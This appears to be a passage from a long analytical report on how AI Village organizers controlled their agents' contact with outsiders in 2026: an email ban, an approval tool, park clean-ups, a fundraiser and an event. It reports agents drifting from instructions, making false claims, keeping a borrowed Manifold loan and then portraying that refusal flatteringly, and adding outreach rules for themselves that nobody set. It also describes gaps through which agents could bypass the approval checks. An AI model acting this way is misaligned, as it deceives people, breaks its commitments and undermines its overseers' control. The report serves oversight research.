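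Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes one kind of block. Nylas sells email software to developers, and since April 2026 its customers have been able to set rules that bar an AI agent from emailing certain recipients or allow it to email only those on a list. The software checks each message before sending it and rejects any that breaks a rule, whatever the agent intended. The organizers could not have used this feature in December, but the idea is simple, and a list could include everyone who had written to the agents first.

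Such a block would probably have stopped all the thank-you emails, because Opus 4.5 sent them from its Village account and showed no sign of wanting to evade anyone. To get around the block, it would have had to open another mailbox, and many free providers ask for a phone number, which the agents do not have. A determined agent might manage this, but most of the failures of 2025 came from agents that had not considered the recipient.

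However, a block on email would not cover contact forms, forums, GitHub or programs that an agent writes for itself. The organizers would have to anticipate each route and close it separately, which would remove many of the tools that the experiment is meant to test. An instruction not to contact strangers covers every route, including ones nobody has thought of, provided the agent understands it that broadly. On 26 December the agents interpreted it more narrowly, so Binksmith had to add GitHub.

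A block without an explanation could also make matters worse, because the agents tend to treat an obstacle as a fault to work around. In February, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two days trying to build a program for sending email. It tried the command line, Google's web pages and two ways of logging in automatically, but all failed, one because a policy on the organization's Google account prohibited it. The agent was apparently not trying to break the rule on contact. Still, an agent this persistent might look for another way to send a rejected email unless someone told it the rejection was deliberate.

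By then, filters had already quarantined many of the confirmation emails that the agents sent to volunteers, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, about a goal from February 2026. It is unclear whether the filters were the organizers', Google's or the recipients'. They caught messages to people who had signed up and wanted the information, as any automatic block can.

### How far an instruction can be trusted

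The ban worked quickly. Binksmith told Willison the same day that the agents were "taking it on board" and changing their approach completely. The email trade site emailexpert also reported, in *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, that it had confirmed the change by reviewing the agents' activity, though it does not describe what it checked. Both reports date from the ban's early days, when the agents were discussing little else.

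The agents have often drifted from the organizers' instructions. Tekofsky found that they developed habits that "overrode explicit instructions over time"; for example, OpenAI models abandoned assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets. During the kindness goal, the agents were counting unconfirmed acts within a day of the message telling them not to. Tekofsky concludes that it is very hard to guarantee how agents will behave.

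A ban is easier to follow than the rule for scoring acts of kindness, because the agent does not have to wait for evidence from a stranger and the prompt repeats the ban on every turn. The ban is also easier to check, because any email to someone who never wrote to the Village is a breach. Agents are therefore more likely to comply with it, though they may still break it.

An agent could also break the ban by accident. To follow it, the agent has to know who wrote first, and the agents' memories of this are not reliable. In the autumn, Sonnet 4.5 read a polite refusal from Heifer International as a sign of engagement, and an agent that made the same mistake under the ban might think it had been invited to continue. A technical block does not depend on the agent's interpretation. An instruction can make unwanted messages much less common, but the organizers need another check to be sure that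 none goes out.

### How approval works

By June 2026, the agents could contact strangers again if a person agreed beforehand. Binksmith describes the procedure in his questions and answers:

1. An agent that wants to contact a real person, or post on a website meant for humans, uses a tool called "request outreach approval".
2. It enters the recipient and the content of the message.
3. The organizers approve or deny the request.
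4. If they deny it, the agent gets an instruction not to go ahead.

The organizers approve a message if it "should provide substantial value to the human recipient". This test is demanding because benefits to the agent, the experiment or the charity the agent is raising money for don't count. An accurate and polite email fails if the recipient gains little from it. Donation appeals are particularly hard to justify, since the main benefit usually goes to someone other than the recipient.

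The agents do not need approval to reply to people who have contacted them or to contact AIs outside the Village.

The tool lets a human approve or deny a message before the agent sends it, as Willison had demanded, but as Binksmith describes it, the tool does not send or block the message itself. The agent still has its own Gmail account, so it could send an email without asking or after a denial, or change the text after approval. The organizers could prevent most of this for email by having the tool send the approved text and blocking other mail to strangers. Binksmith does not explain why they have not done so.

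The organizers also have to judge what a stranger will value. They misjudged this in December, though they have since seen how such messages can go wrong. Reviewing messages gets harder as the Village grows. If each of the 27 agents of August 2026 made two requests a day, the organizers would have 54 messages a day to review, and judging their value and checking their claims would take much longer than reading them.

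The exemption for outside AIs follows from a goal Tekofsky set the agents on 23 March 2026, to contact AI agents elsewhere on the internet. According to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), the agents opened more than 20 issues (public reports) on the GitHub pages of outside agent projects within half an hour. Some of those issues turned out not to exist, so the real number is uncertain. The agents also exchanged messages with more than 15 outside AIs.

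Contact with an AI wastes no human's time if only the AI reads it, but people usually run the GitHub projects on which agents are developed, and they may read the issues too. An outside AI can also pass a message on. The Village's agents wanted to send a comment on AI identity to NIST, the US standards agency, but email quarantines and website errors blocked their own attempts. An outside agent with a human companion then helped submit it. The comment was probably harmless, since agencies invite the public to comment on such documents. But an agent could use the same route to reach a person who had not asked to hear from it, and the exemption does not clearly rule this out.

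### When and why the ban gave way

The tool appeared on Day 378 of the Village, according to AI Digest's AI-written summary of the second charity fundraiser. That fundraiser began on Day 366, 2 April 2026, so Day 378 was 14 April. By then the ban had lasted 109 days. A fault lost all the requests the agents made on the tool's first day, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day, so the organizers could not have approved anything through the tool before 15 April.

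The tool's original name was "request_approval_for_unsolicited_outreach". In a post from the fundraiser, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly wrote that the rule barred unsolicited outreach to humans without explicit prior approval (gemini-3-1-pro, in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*). It said that it and its teammates had submitted several requests covering Reddit, GitHub and the Effective Altruism Forum, and were waiting for answers. The campaign stood at $320, just above the $300 reported for Day 378, so some of those requests may have been among those the fault destroyed.

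The rule seems to have been looser in April than in June. The post lists places where the agents could still publish while they waited, including two sites meant for humans (Twitter and DEV Community, the programmers' blogging site where the post appeared). In April, the agents may not have needed approval to post on their own accounts, whose readers choose to visit, as long as they did not approach anyone directly. But Binksmith described the rule in June as covering any post on a site meant for humans. Either the organizers tightened the rule in between, or his short answer leaves out an exception.

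Binksmith says the system exists because the agents are poor judges of what their messages are worth to people. This explains why a human should check the messages, but not why the organizers started to allow some again, since the ban had already dealt with that problem.

The agents' goals in early 2026 may explain the change. In February they had to organize park clean-ups, which need volunteers, and in April they had to raise as much money as they could. Under a complete ban, they could only wait for people to find them, even when they had a good reason to write to someone. The organizers had given them email accounts to test this kind of work. Approval lets the organizers continue that test while refusing messages that would annoy people. The change came 12 days into a fundraiser, which supports this explanation, but neither Binksmith nor Tekofsky gives it as the reason.

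Unlike the ban, the approval requirement lets the organizers see whom an agent would have contacted and what it would have written, even if they reject the message.

### Three messages under the rules

The email to Pike breaks the December ban, because Pike had never written to the agents. Under the approval rule, Opus 4.5 would have had to submit his address and the six paragraphs about his career. The organizers should refuse the request, since the email contains nothing new to Pike and nothing he could use, even though it was accurate and openly from an AI. But they might well have approved the same request before Christmas, when they did not expect such emails to upset people. The form also does not require the agent to say how it found the address, so a reviewer might not notice that Opus 4.5 had taken it from a code change on GitHub.

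A pitch for the benefits screener is harder to judge. The ban forbids it, but the tool could be valuable to an organization that helps poor families apply for government programs. A reviewer might approve a short, truthful email to one such organization if the screener worked. GiveDirectly would be a poor choice, because a charity that hands out cash has no obvious use for the screener.

The reviewer would also have to notice false claims. The request contains the message's text but no evidence for it, so someone who read that Heifer International was deploying the screener worldwide would have to check with Heifer or look through the agents' mail. This claim would have been easier to notice because it is striking and the organizers had never heard of such a deployment.

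In its April post, the agent describes making a separate request for each piece of outreach. If the organizers had required this in October, a reviewer would have seen the same pitch dozens of times, with Heifer's supposed role growing from one email to the next.

Under either rule, Opus 4.5 could answer Goldberg's interview request without asking for approval. Goldberg had chosen to contact an AI and presumably wanted a reply. The organizers do not check such replies beforehand, so an agent could still give Goldberg false information or promise something it cannot deliver.

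The exemption is less clear for people who write back to complain. Abramov had asked for a confirmation, so a reply to him would be welcome. Van Rossum had only told the agent to stop, so an apology would be another unwanted email. Both men had literally contacted the agents, but only because an agent had emailed them first. The published rule does not distinguish between them or settle whether a charity that declines an offer has started a conversation. A sensible agent would answer Abramov and not write to van Rossum or the charity again.

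### What the organizers have not published

AI Village's newsletter carried the same description of the rule in July 2026, with no figures on how it had worked. The missing information includes:

- how many requests the agents have made, and which agents made them
- how many the organizers approved, and their reasons for refusing the others
- how long the agents wait for an answer, apart from the remark in AI Digest's summary that approvals during the April fundraiser were "slow"
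- how often an agent contacted someone without asking, ignored a refusal or changed an approved text
- the exact wording of the instruction in the prompt, and the dates on which it changed

Researchers may be able to fill some of these gaps from the project's full records, but the organizers review each application for access by hand. The records include a file of dated changes to the prompt and tools, according to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*. The organizers left the exact prompts out of the release and may share them separately with researchers they have vetted. The records also contain about 1.14 million steps that the agents took on their computers, with screenshots. Someone with access could compare the requests for approval with the emails the agents sent and count the breaches.

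## Contact with outsiders under the new rules in 2026

In 2026 the agents recruited volunteers for a park clean-up, looked for AIs run by other people, raised $510 for charity and held an event in San Francisco. One agent borrowed play money from a stranger and refused to pay it back. The December ban was in force during the clean-up, the search for other AIs and the start of the fundraiser, and the approval rule applied from mid-April. There is public evidence that the agents asked for approval only for the fundraiser.

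### Park clean-ups under the ban

On 9 February the organizers asked the agents to adopt a park and get it cleaned. The agents compared litter complaints and chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They needed volunteers but could not write to strangers, and there was no approval tool yet.

According to AI Digest, several agents formally requested human helpers, and nobody responded. The agents had more success when they published something and waited. They wrote articles about why parks get dirty, and one San Francisco volunteer said an article had caught their attention. A woman called Alice, known on GitHub as bearsharktopus-dev, offered to spread the word on Tumblr. By Friday, 13 people had signed up, ten for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores. Alice had also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative and sent the agents photographs.

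This way of recruiting fits the ban, since Alice chose to tell her own followers. Another contact, with San Francisco's parks department, is harder to reconcile with the ban. The department "responded" that it needed three to four weeks' notice, so somebody had presumably written to it first. The sender could have been a volunteer, an agent with the organizers' permission, or an agent breaking the rule.

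The ban did not make the agents' information more reliable. Their documents gave an address for Devoe Park that would have sent volunteers to a different park three miles away. Gemini 3 Pro noticed the error on Thursday, two days before the clean-up. The approval rule would not have caught it either, because agents may reply freely to people who have contacted them.

The Bronx clean-up took place. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile written by an AI model, lists 180 gallons collected but gives no attendance figure.

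### Looking for other AIs

On 23 March, Tekofsky asked the agents to interact with AI agents outside the Village. She did not mention the restrictions on contacting people or commenting on GitHub. The agents could reasonably take her request as permission to write to AIs, but it was unclear what they should do when a human maintained the project they were writing to.

Besides opening public reports on GitHub, the agents used A2A, a protocol for sending messages directly between AI agents. AI Digest reports that the agents found more than 96 others in online directories, and that about 30% of those had a working address.

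Several of the replies were substantive. Mycelnet, a network of more than 14 agents, had already studied the Village's records and found that its agents sent about twice as many messages in the first half hour of a session. Another project, CogniRelay, accepted Claude Opus 4.5 as a test subject for its memory software. Neo.mjs, a software project, offered to demonstrate its tools. This outreach got a much better response than the thank-you emails, probably because many of the recipients had listed themselves in directories so that they could be contacted.

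### The anniversary fundraiser

On 2 April 2026, a year after the first fundraiser began, Binksmith asked the agents to again choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. He recommended a widely known one, and they picked Doctors Without Borders (MSF). To keep the comparison with the first fundraiser fair, only four agents took part at first. The others played a role-playing game in a separate chat room.

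Tekofsky writes that the organizers wanted to run the best available models for about as many hours as in 2025. The hours in this table come from AI Digest's timeline and include only the time the group was running.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the start | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Calendar days | 38 | 23 |
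| Running hours | 66 | 93 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average per supporter | about $76 | $30 |

The newer models had about 40% more running time but raised only about a quarter as much. The number of supporters fell, but the average donation fell more, by 60%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined only in the last days.

The donation page, claude.opus.46.model's *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $505 raised toward a $5,000 goal. The remaining $5 probably came through MSF's own donation system, since the agents also counted donations made there in their total.

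#### Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum

The agents again appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a forum for humans. Their posts can be found at a web address for bots, but according to the EA Forum, the bot site has the same content as the main one and exists so that automated programs do not slow the main site down.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) posted the first appeal on 2 April, in the forum's open thread for the quarter. It introduced itself as an AI agent and called emergency medical care one of the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis", without naming any analysis. It also listed DeepSeek among the collaborating models, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was in the room that was not taking part.

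Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) then posted two updates in the same thread, reporting $65 from two donors on 3 April and $115 from three on 7 April. Both updates appear to have negative scores. A reader asked the agents to study the forum's norms, because their comments were promotional and might be spam, and because the agents had not made clear what MSF had to do with effective altruism.

The second complaint follows partly from Binksmith's advice. In 2025 the agents had chosen charities with cost-effectiveness estimates that many forum readers trusted. A famous charity is easier to explain to the general public, but these readers wanted to know why it was a better choice than the charities they already supported.

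The approval tool appeared a week after the last of these posts, so the agents could not have submitted them through it. It is unclear whether they asked Binksmith in the chat. The December ban named email and GitHub, so they may have thought that a public thread was allowed. By the time the campaign had reached $320, Gemini 3.1 Pro was listing the same forum among the places where it needed approval. Under the test Binksmith described in June, the organizers should refuse such an appeal because it offers the reader very little.

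Gemini 3.1 Pro also tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, and was annoyed to learn that its writing did not look human. Tekofsky does not say when this happened or whether Gemini had approval.

#### Asking machines for money

The agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs. They had just spent a week meeting these AIs and already had accounts on sites like The Colony and 4claw, where AI agents post messages for one another. On ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents that had 37 writers, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

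*FINAL COUNTDOWN* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and colleagues, 2026), a post on DEV, a site for human programmers, included a slogan suggested by a supporter: "Tell your human to donate to MSF." The slogan addressed AI readers, who can help a charity only by persuading a person to give. If an outside agent had followed this advice, its owner would have received an appeal that nobody at Sage had reviewed.

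At least one donor had a link to an AI platform. AI Digest reports that AliKelDev, who donated near the end, had earlier helped Gemini 3.1 Pro verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for AIs.

The posts on DEV also contained a false comparison. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro asked developers in *AI Agents Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* for the last $27 needed to beat "last year's benchmark of $232". Later that day the four agents announced that they had beaten it with $235. They believed this, but the previous year's true total was more than eight times as high. Both posts gave 2 p.m. that day as the deadline, though Binksmith's message had set no end date and the fundraiser went on for two more weeks.

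#### Why the total was lower

Tekofsky mainly blames a loss of human interest. People watching the agents had given most of the money in 2025. A year later, viewers could no longer join the group chat, and many people had become used to AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less novel.

The closed chat is a plausible cause, because some of the 2025 donors had names like those viewers used there. A viewer who has just helped an agent may feel like part of the project and give more. The agents still had some human help in 2026. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, found broken links and suggested that the agents make a game. Minuteandone also pointed out that the campaign's thank-you letter generator was misleading, since the agents did not write the letters. According to AI Digest, the agents fixed such problems quickly.

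The effect of novelty is harder to test. The average donation could be lower because people cared less or because the first campaign had a few unusually generous donors.

The restrictions on contact probably explain little of the difference between the two years, because the 2025 agents had reached hardly any strangers by email either. The results from autumn 2025 don't suggest that mass emails would have helped, since about 300 attempts won over no charity and only a handful of players. The restrictions may have kept the 2026 agents from getting some donations, but slow approvals were not a problem in the first 12 days, when the tool did not exist.

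Appealing to machines was a poor use of the agents' time, though it did not cut off any source of money they had in 2025. The older agents had also wasted much of their time on planning documents and Gmail forms.

The timing of the donations makes all of these explanations less certain. About two weeks into each campaign, the 2025 agents had raised about $400 and the 2026 agents $300. The 2025 total then rose by about $1,300 in a single week. Without that week, the first campaign would have raised under $700. A few large gifts or a burst of publicity in April 2025 could therefore explain most of the difference between the two years, in which case the difference would be weak evidence about the models or the rules.

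The agents also produced far more in 2026, including 29 campaign pages, two games, a collaborative poem and two videos. They may have needed more visitors rather than more content, since GPT-5.4's Twitter account had barely ten followers.

### An event with a human organizer

On 8 June, Tekofsky asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 to organize an event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reproduces her instructions. The agents could choose any kind of event and had a $1,000 budget and a week of help from Larissa Schiavo, an experienced local organizer who had worked with earlier Village agents. Schiavo could object to proposals or suggest alternatives, but was supposed to support the agents' aims rather than her own.

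The agents settled on an "AI Village Showcase" and chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people, from two venues that Schiavo offered. She signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and tested the equipment. When she objected to the agents' decision not to print QR codes, they reversed it within an hour.

This arrangement gave the organizers more control than the approval tool did. An agent can ignore a refusal and send an email from its own account, but these agents could not rent a room or buy a cake unless Schiavo did it for them. The arrangement also made things easier for people outside the project, since the venue's staff could deal with a person who understood what she was signing.

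Invitations went out through an event page on Partiful, a site for managing guest lists, and through AI Digest's newsletter. After the newsletter went out, 37 people had said they were coming, and eventually more than 70 said so. The newsletter's readers had signed up to hear from the organizers, so that invitation was not unsolicited. GPT-5.5 ranked journalists, which suggests that the agents considered approaching the press, but AI Digest does not mention any message to journalists or a request to send one. The approval rule should already have applied, since the tool was two months old.

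Fifteen people came on 13 June, about one in five of those who had accepted. A free event announced five days ahead will usually have many no-shows, because guests lose nothing by changing their minds. But the newer agents drew fewer people than the 23 who came when agents organized a gathering in a San Francisco park in 2025, even though they had a venue, a budget and a professional organizer.

The guests also had to wait for the agents. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its opening cue because it was rewriting its memory, and Kimi K2.6 repeatedly went silent. When a guest named Toshi held up a coat hanger, three agents confidently identified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth or strap, and a blank white rectangle. Toshi complained that the event felt like a generic "AI creativity lab", and Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had planned it too cautiously because they were afraid of failing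 in public. AI Digest described this exchange as the high point of the night.

### The loan on Manifold

That summer the organizers gave each agent its own long-running goal. From 6 July, Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize its "mana", the play money that people use to bet on future events on the forecasting site Manifold. It accepted a loan of 5,000 mana from a user called Bayesian, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed messages between them.

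AI Digest lists a post on its site, *The Ṁ5,000 Loan*, whose long title tells the story in the agent's voice: it borrowed from a stranger, bet everything on tennis and refused to repay. A more detailed account comes from an observer, floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, who links the main events to the project's replay. The times encoded in the links match the stated ones, apart from one marked as approximate. In Pacific time, the sequence was:

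- **6 August, about 11:51 a.m.:** Opus 4.6 realizes that the loan is due the next day and that its mana is tied up in bets on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. It had wrongly believed that he had won two Grand Slam titles. It considers selling the bets at a loss in order to repay.
- **1:55 p.m.:** Opus 4.5 tells three Manifold users that the bets are being sold. Immediately afterwards, someone breaks into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sends most of its mana away.
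- **2:24 p.m.:** A user called crthpl asks, through Opus 4.5, that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message.
- **3:24 p.m.:** GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal is to look after the other agents' well-being, warns the group of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign".
- **3:57 p.m.:** Opus 4.6 rewrites a note in its memory about ignoring spam. The note now reads "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".
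- **7 August, 12:07 p.m.:** It refuses to repay even if another user, aydi, gives it the full amount. Sending Ṁ5,150, it explains, would "gut my balance and directly contradict my goal".

After the break-in, Manifold users sent Opus 4.6 more than Ṁ5,000, and three of the agents put its balance above Ṁ5,800 in a draft post. The title of the project's post could suggest instead that the agent lost the money and had nothing to repay with. floomf2653 disputes the draft's explanation for the gifts, but not the amount. Most of the money came from one user, JimAusman, who had asked Opus 4.6 to use it to repay the loan. By that account, the agent had enough to repay the Ṁ5,150 and chose to keep the money. GLM-5.2 mentions a payment of Ṁ100 as a sign of good faith.

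Dozens of people paid Manifold's Ṁ10 message fee to tell Opus 4.6 to honor the loan. The agents' draft wrongly described these payments as gifts from the community to repair the damage from the hack.

#### Why the agent changed its mind

floomf2653 blames GLM-5.2's warning for the change. Opus 4.6 had meant to repay that morning, and after the warning it treated reminders, offers of help and actual threats as the same kind of pressure. The order of events supports this, but Opus 4.6 gave its goal as the reason. The goal alone can't explain the change, since it was already in force when the agent was planning to repay. More likely, the warning gave Opus 4.6 a reason to ignore its creditors, and the goal gave it a reason to keep their money.

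Some caution was sensible, because someone had just stolen Ṁ1,765 by taking an access token from a file that other users could read, according to AI Digest's profile. The thief later returned the mana, and floomf2653 reports that the break-in was "white hat", meaning the hacker intended no harm. But crthpl wanted the mana to go to Bayesian, who had made the loan, so Opus 4.6 could have paid Bayesian's account without trusting crthpl.

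The next morning, Opus 4.5 found a message in its outbox about sending the mana to Bayesian and could not remember writing it. It suspected social engineering and wondered whether it had been hacked. floomf2653 traced the message to Opus 4.5's own work the previous afternoon. GLM-5.2 believed the false alarm, and the agents' draft described the message as an attack by an impersonator. AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.6 still describes "a pressure campaign of impersonators" and praises the agent for holding firm. As with Heifer International's supposed review of the benefits screener, an AI-written summary on the organizers' own site repeats the agents' mistake.

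#### What the approval rule covered

The July copy of AI Village's questions and answers confirms that the approval rule was in force. There is no sign that Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 asked for approval, but they may not have needed it, because the rule exempts replies to people who contact the agents first. AI Digest writes that Opus 4.6 "accepted" the loan, which may mean that Bayesian offered it and the agents were only replying.

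The exemption is based on the assumption that a person who writes to an agent wants a reply, which was surely true of Bayesian. But a reply can also contain a promise, and no human had to review this one before the agent made it. A rule requiring approval for loans and other commitments would have covered this case, even though an outsider started the conversation.

The loss was in play money, so the material harm was small, though floomf2653 reports that people were very upset. Opus 4.5 also published its own version on Substack, portraying the refusal as an AI standing up to public pressure. Anyone who read only that post would have seen an unpaid debt presented in a flattering way. Opus 4.6's goal ran until 6 November, and neither account mentions a later repayment. No similar dispute with an outsider appears in the post titles on AI Digest's site up to late November.

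### Agents that restrict themselves

Some agents became too cautious. In late August 2026 the organizers reported that the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had begun to limit their own outreach more strictly than their prompts did. One of them, Luna, had filled its memory with rules against bothering or messaging anyone, although its goal was to reach out to other AI agents and it did not need approval to do so.

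The organizers don't explain why these agents held back messages or say how many they held back. OpenAI may have trained the models to be more careful about contacting people, but the way agents store memories is probably also a cause. When an agent shortens its memory, a sensible note like "do not message this person" can become "do not message people", with no record of the reason. Opus 4.6's note about the loan hardened in a similar way within one afternoon.

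By contacting nobody, Luna avoided sending spam but could not do its job. An agent with a rule against bothering anyone might also fail to report problems to the help address that the organizers include in every agent's prompt for that purpose. The organizers raised Luna's case while discussing agents at OpenAI that had not alerted humans to misconduct by other agents, partly because those agents worried that doing so would count as manipulation. There is no public evidence that Luna kept quiet about anything serious.
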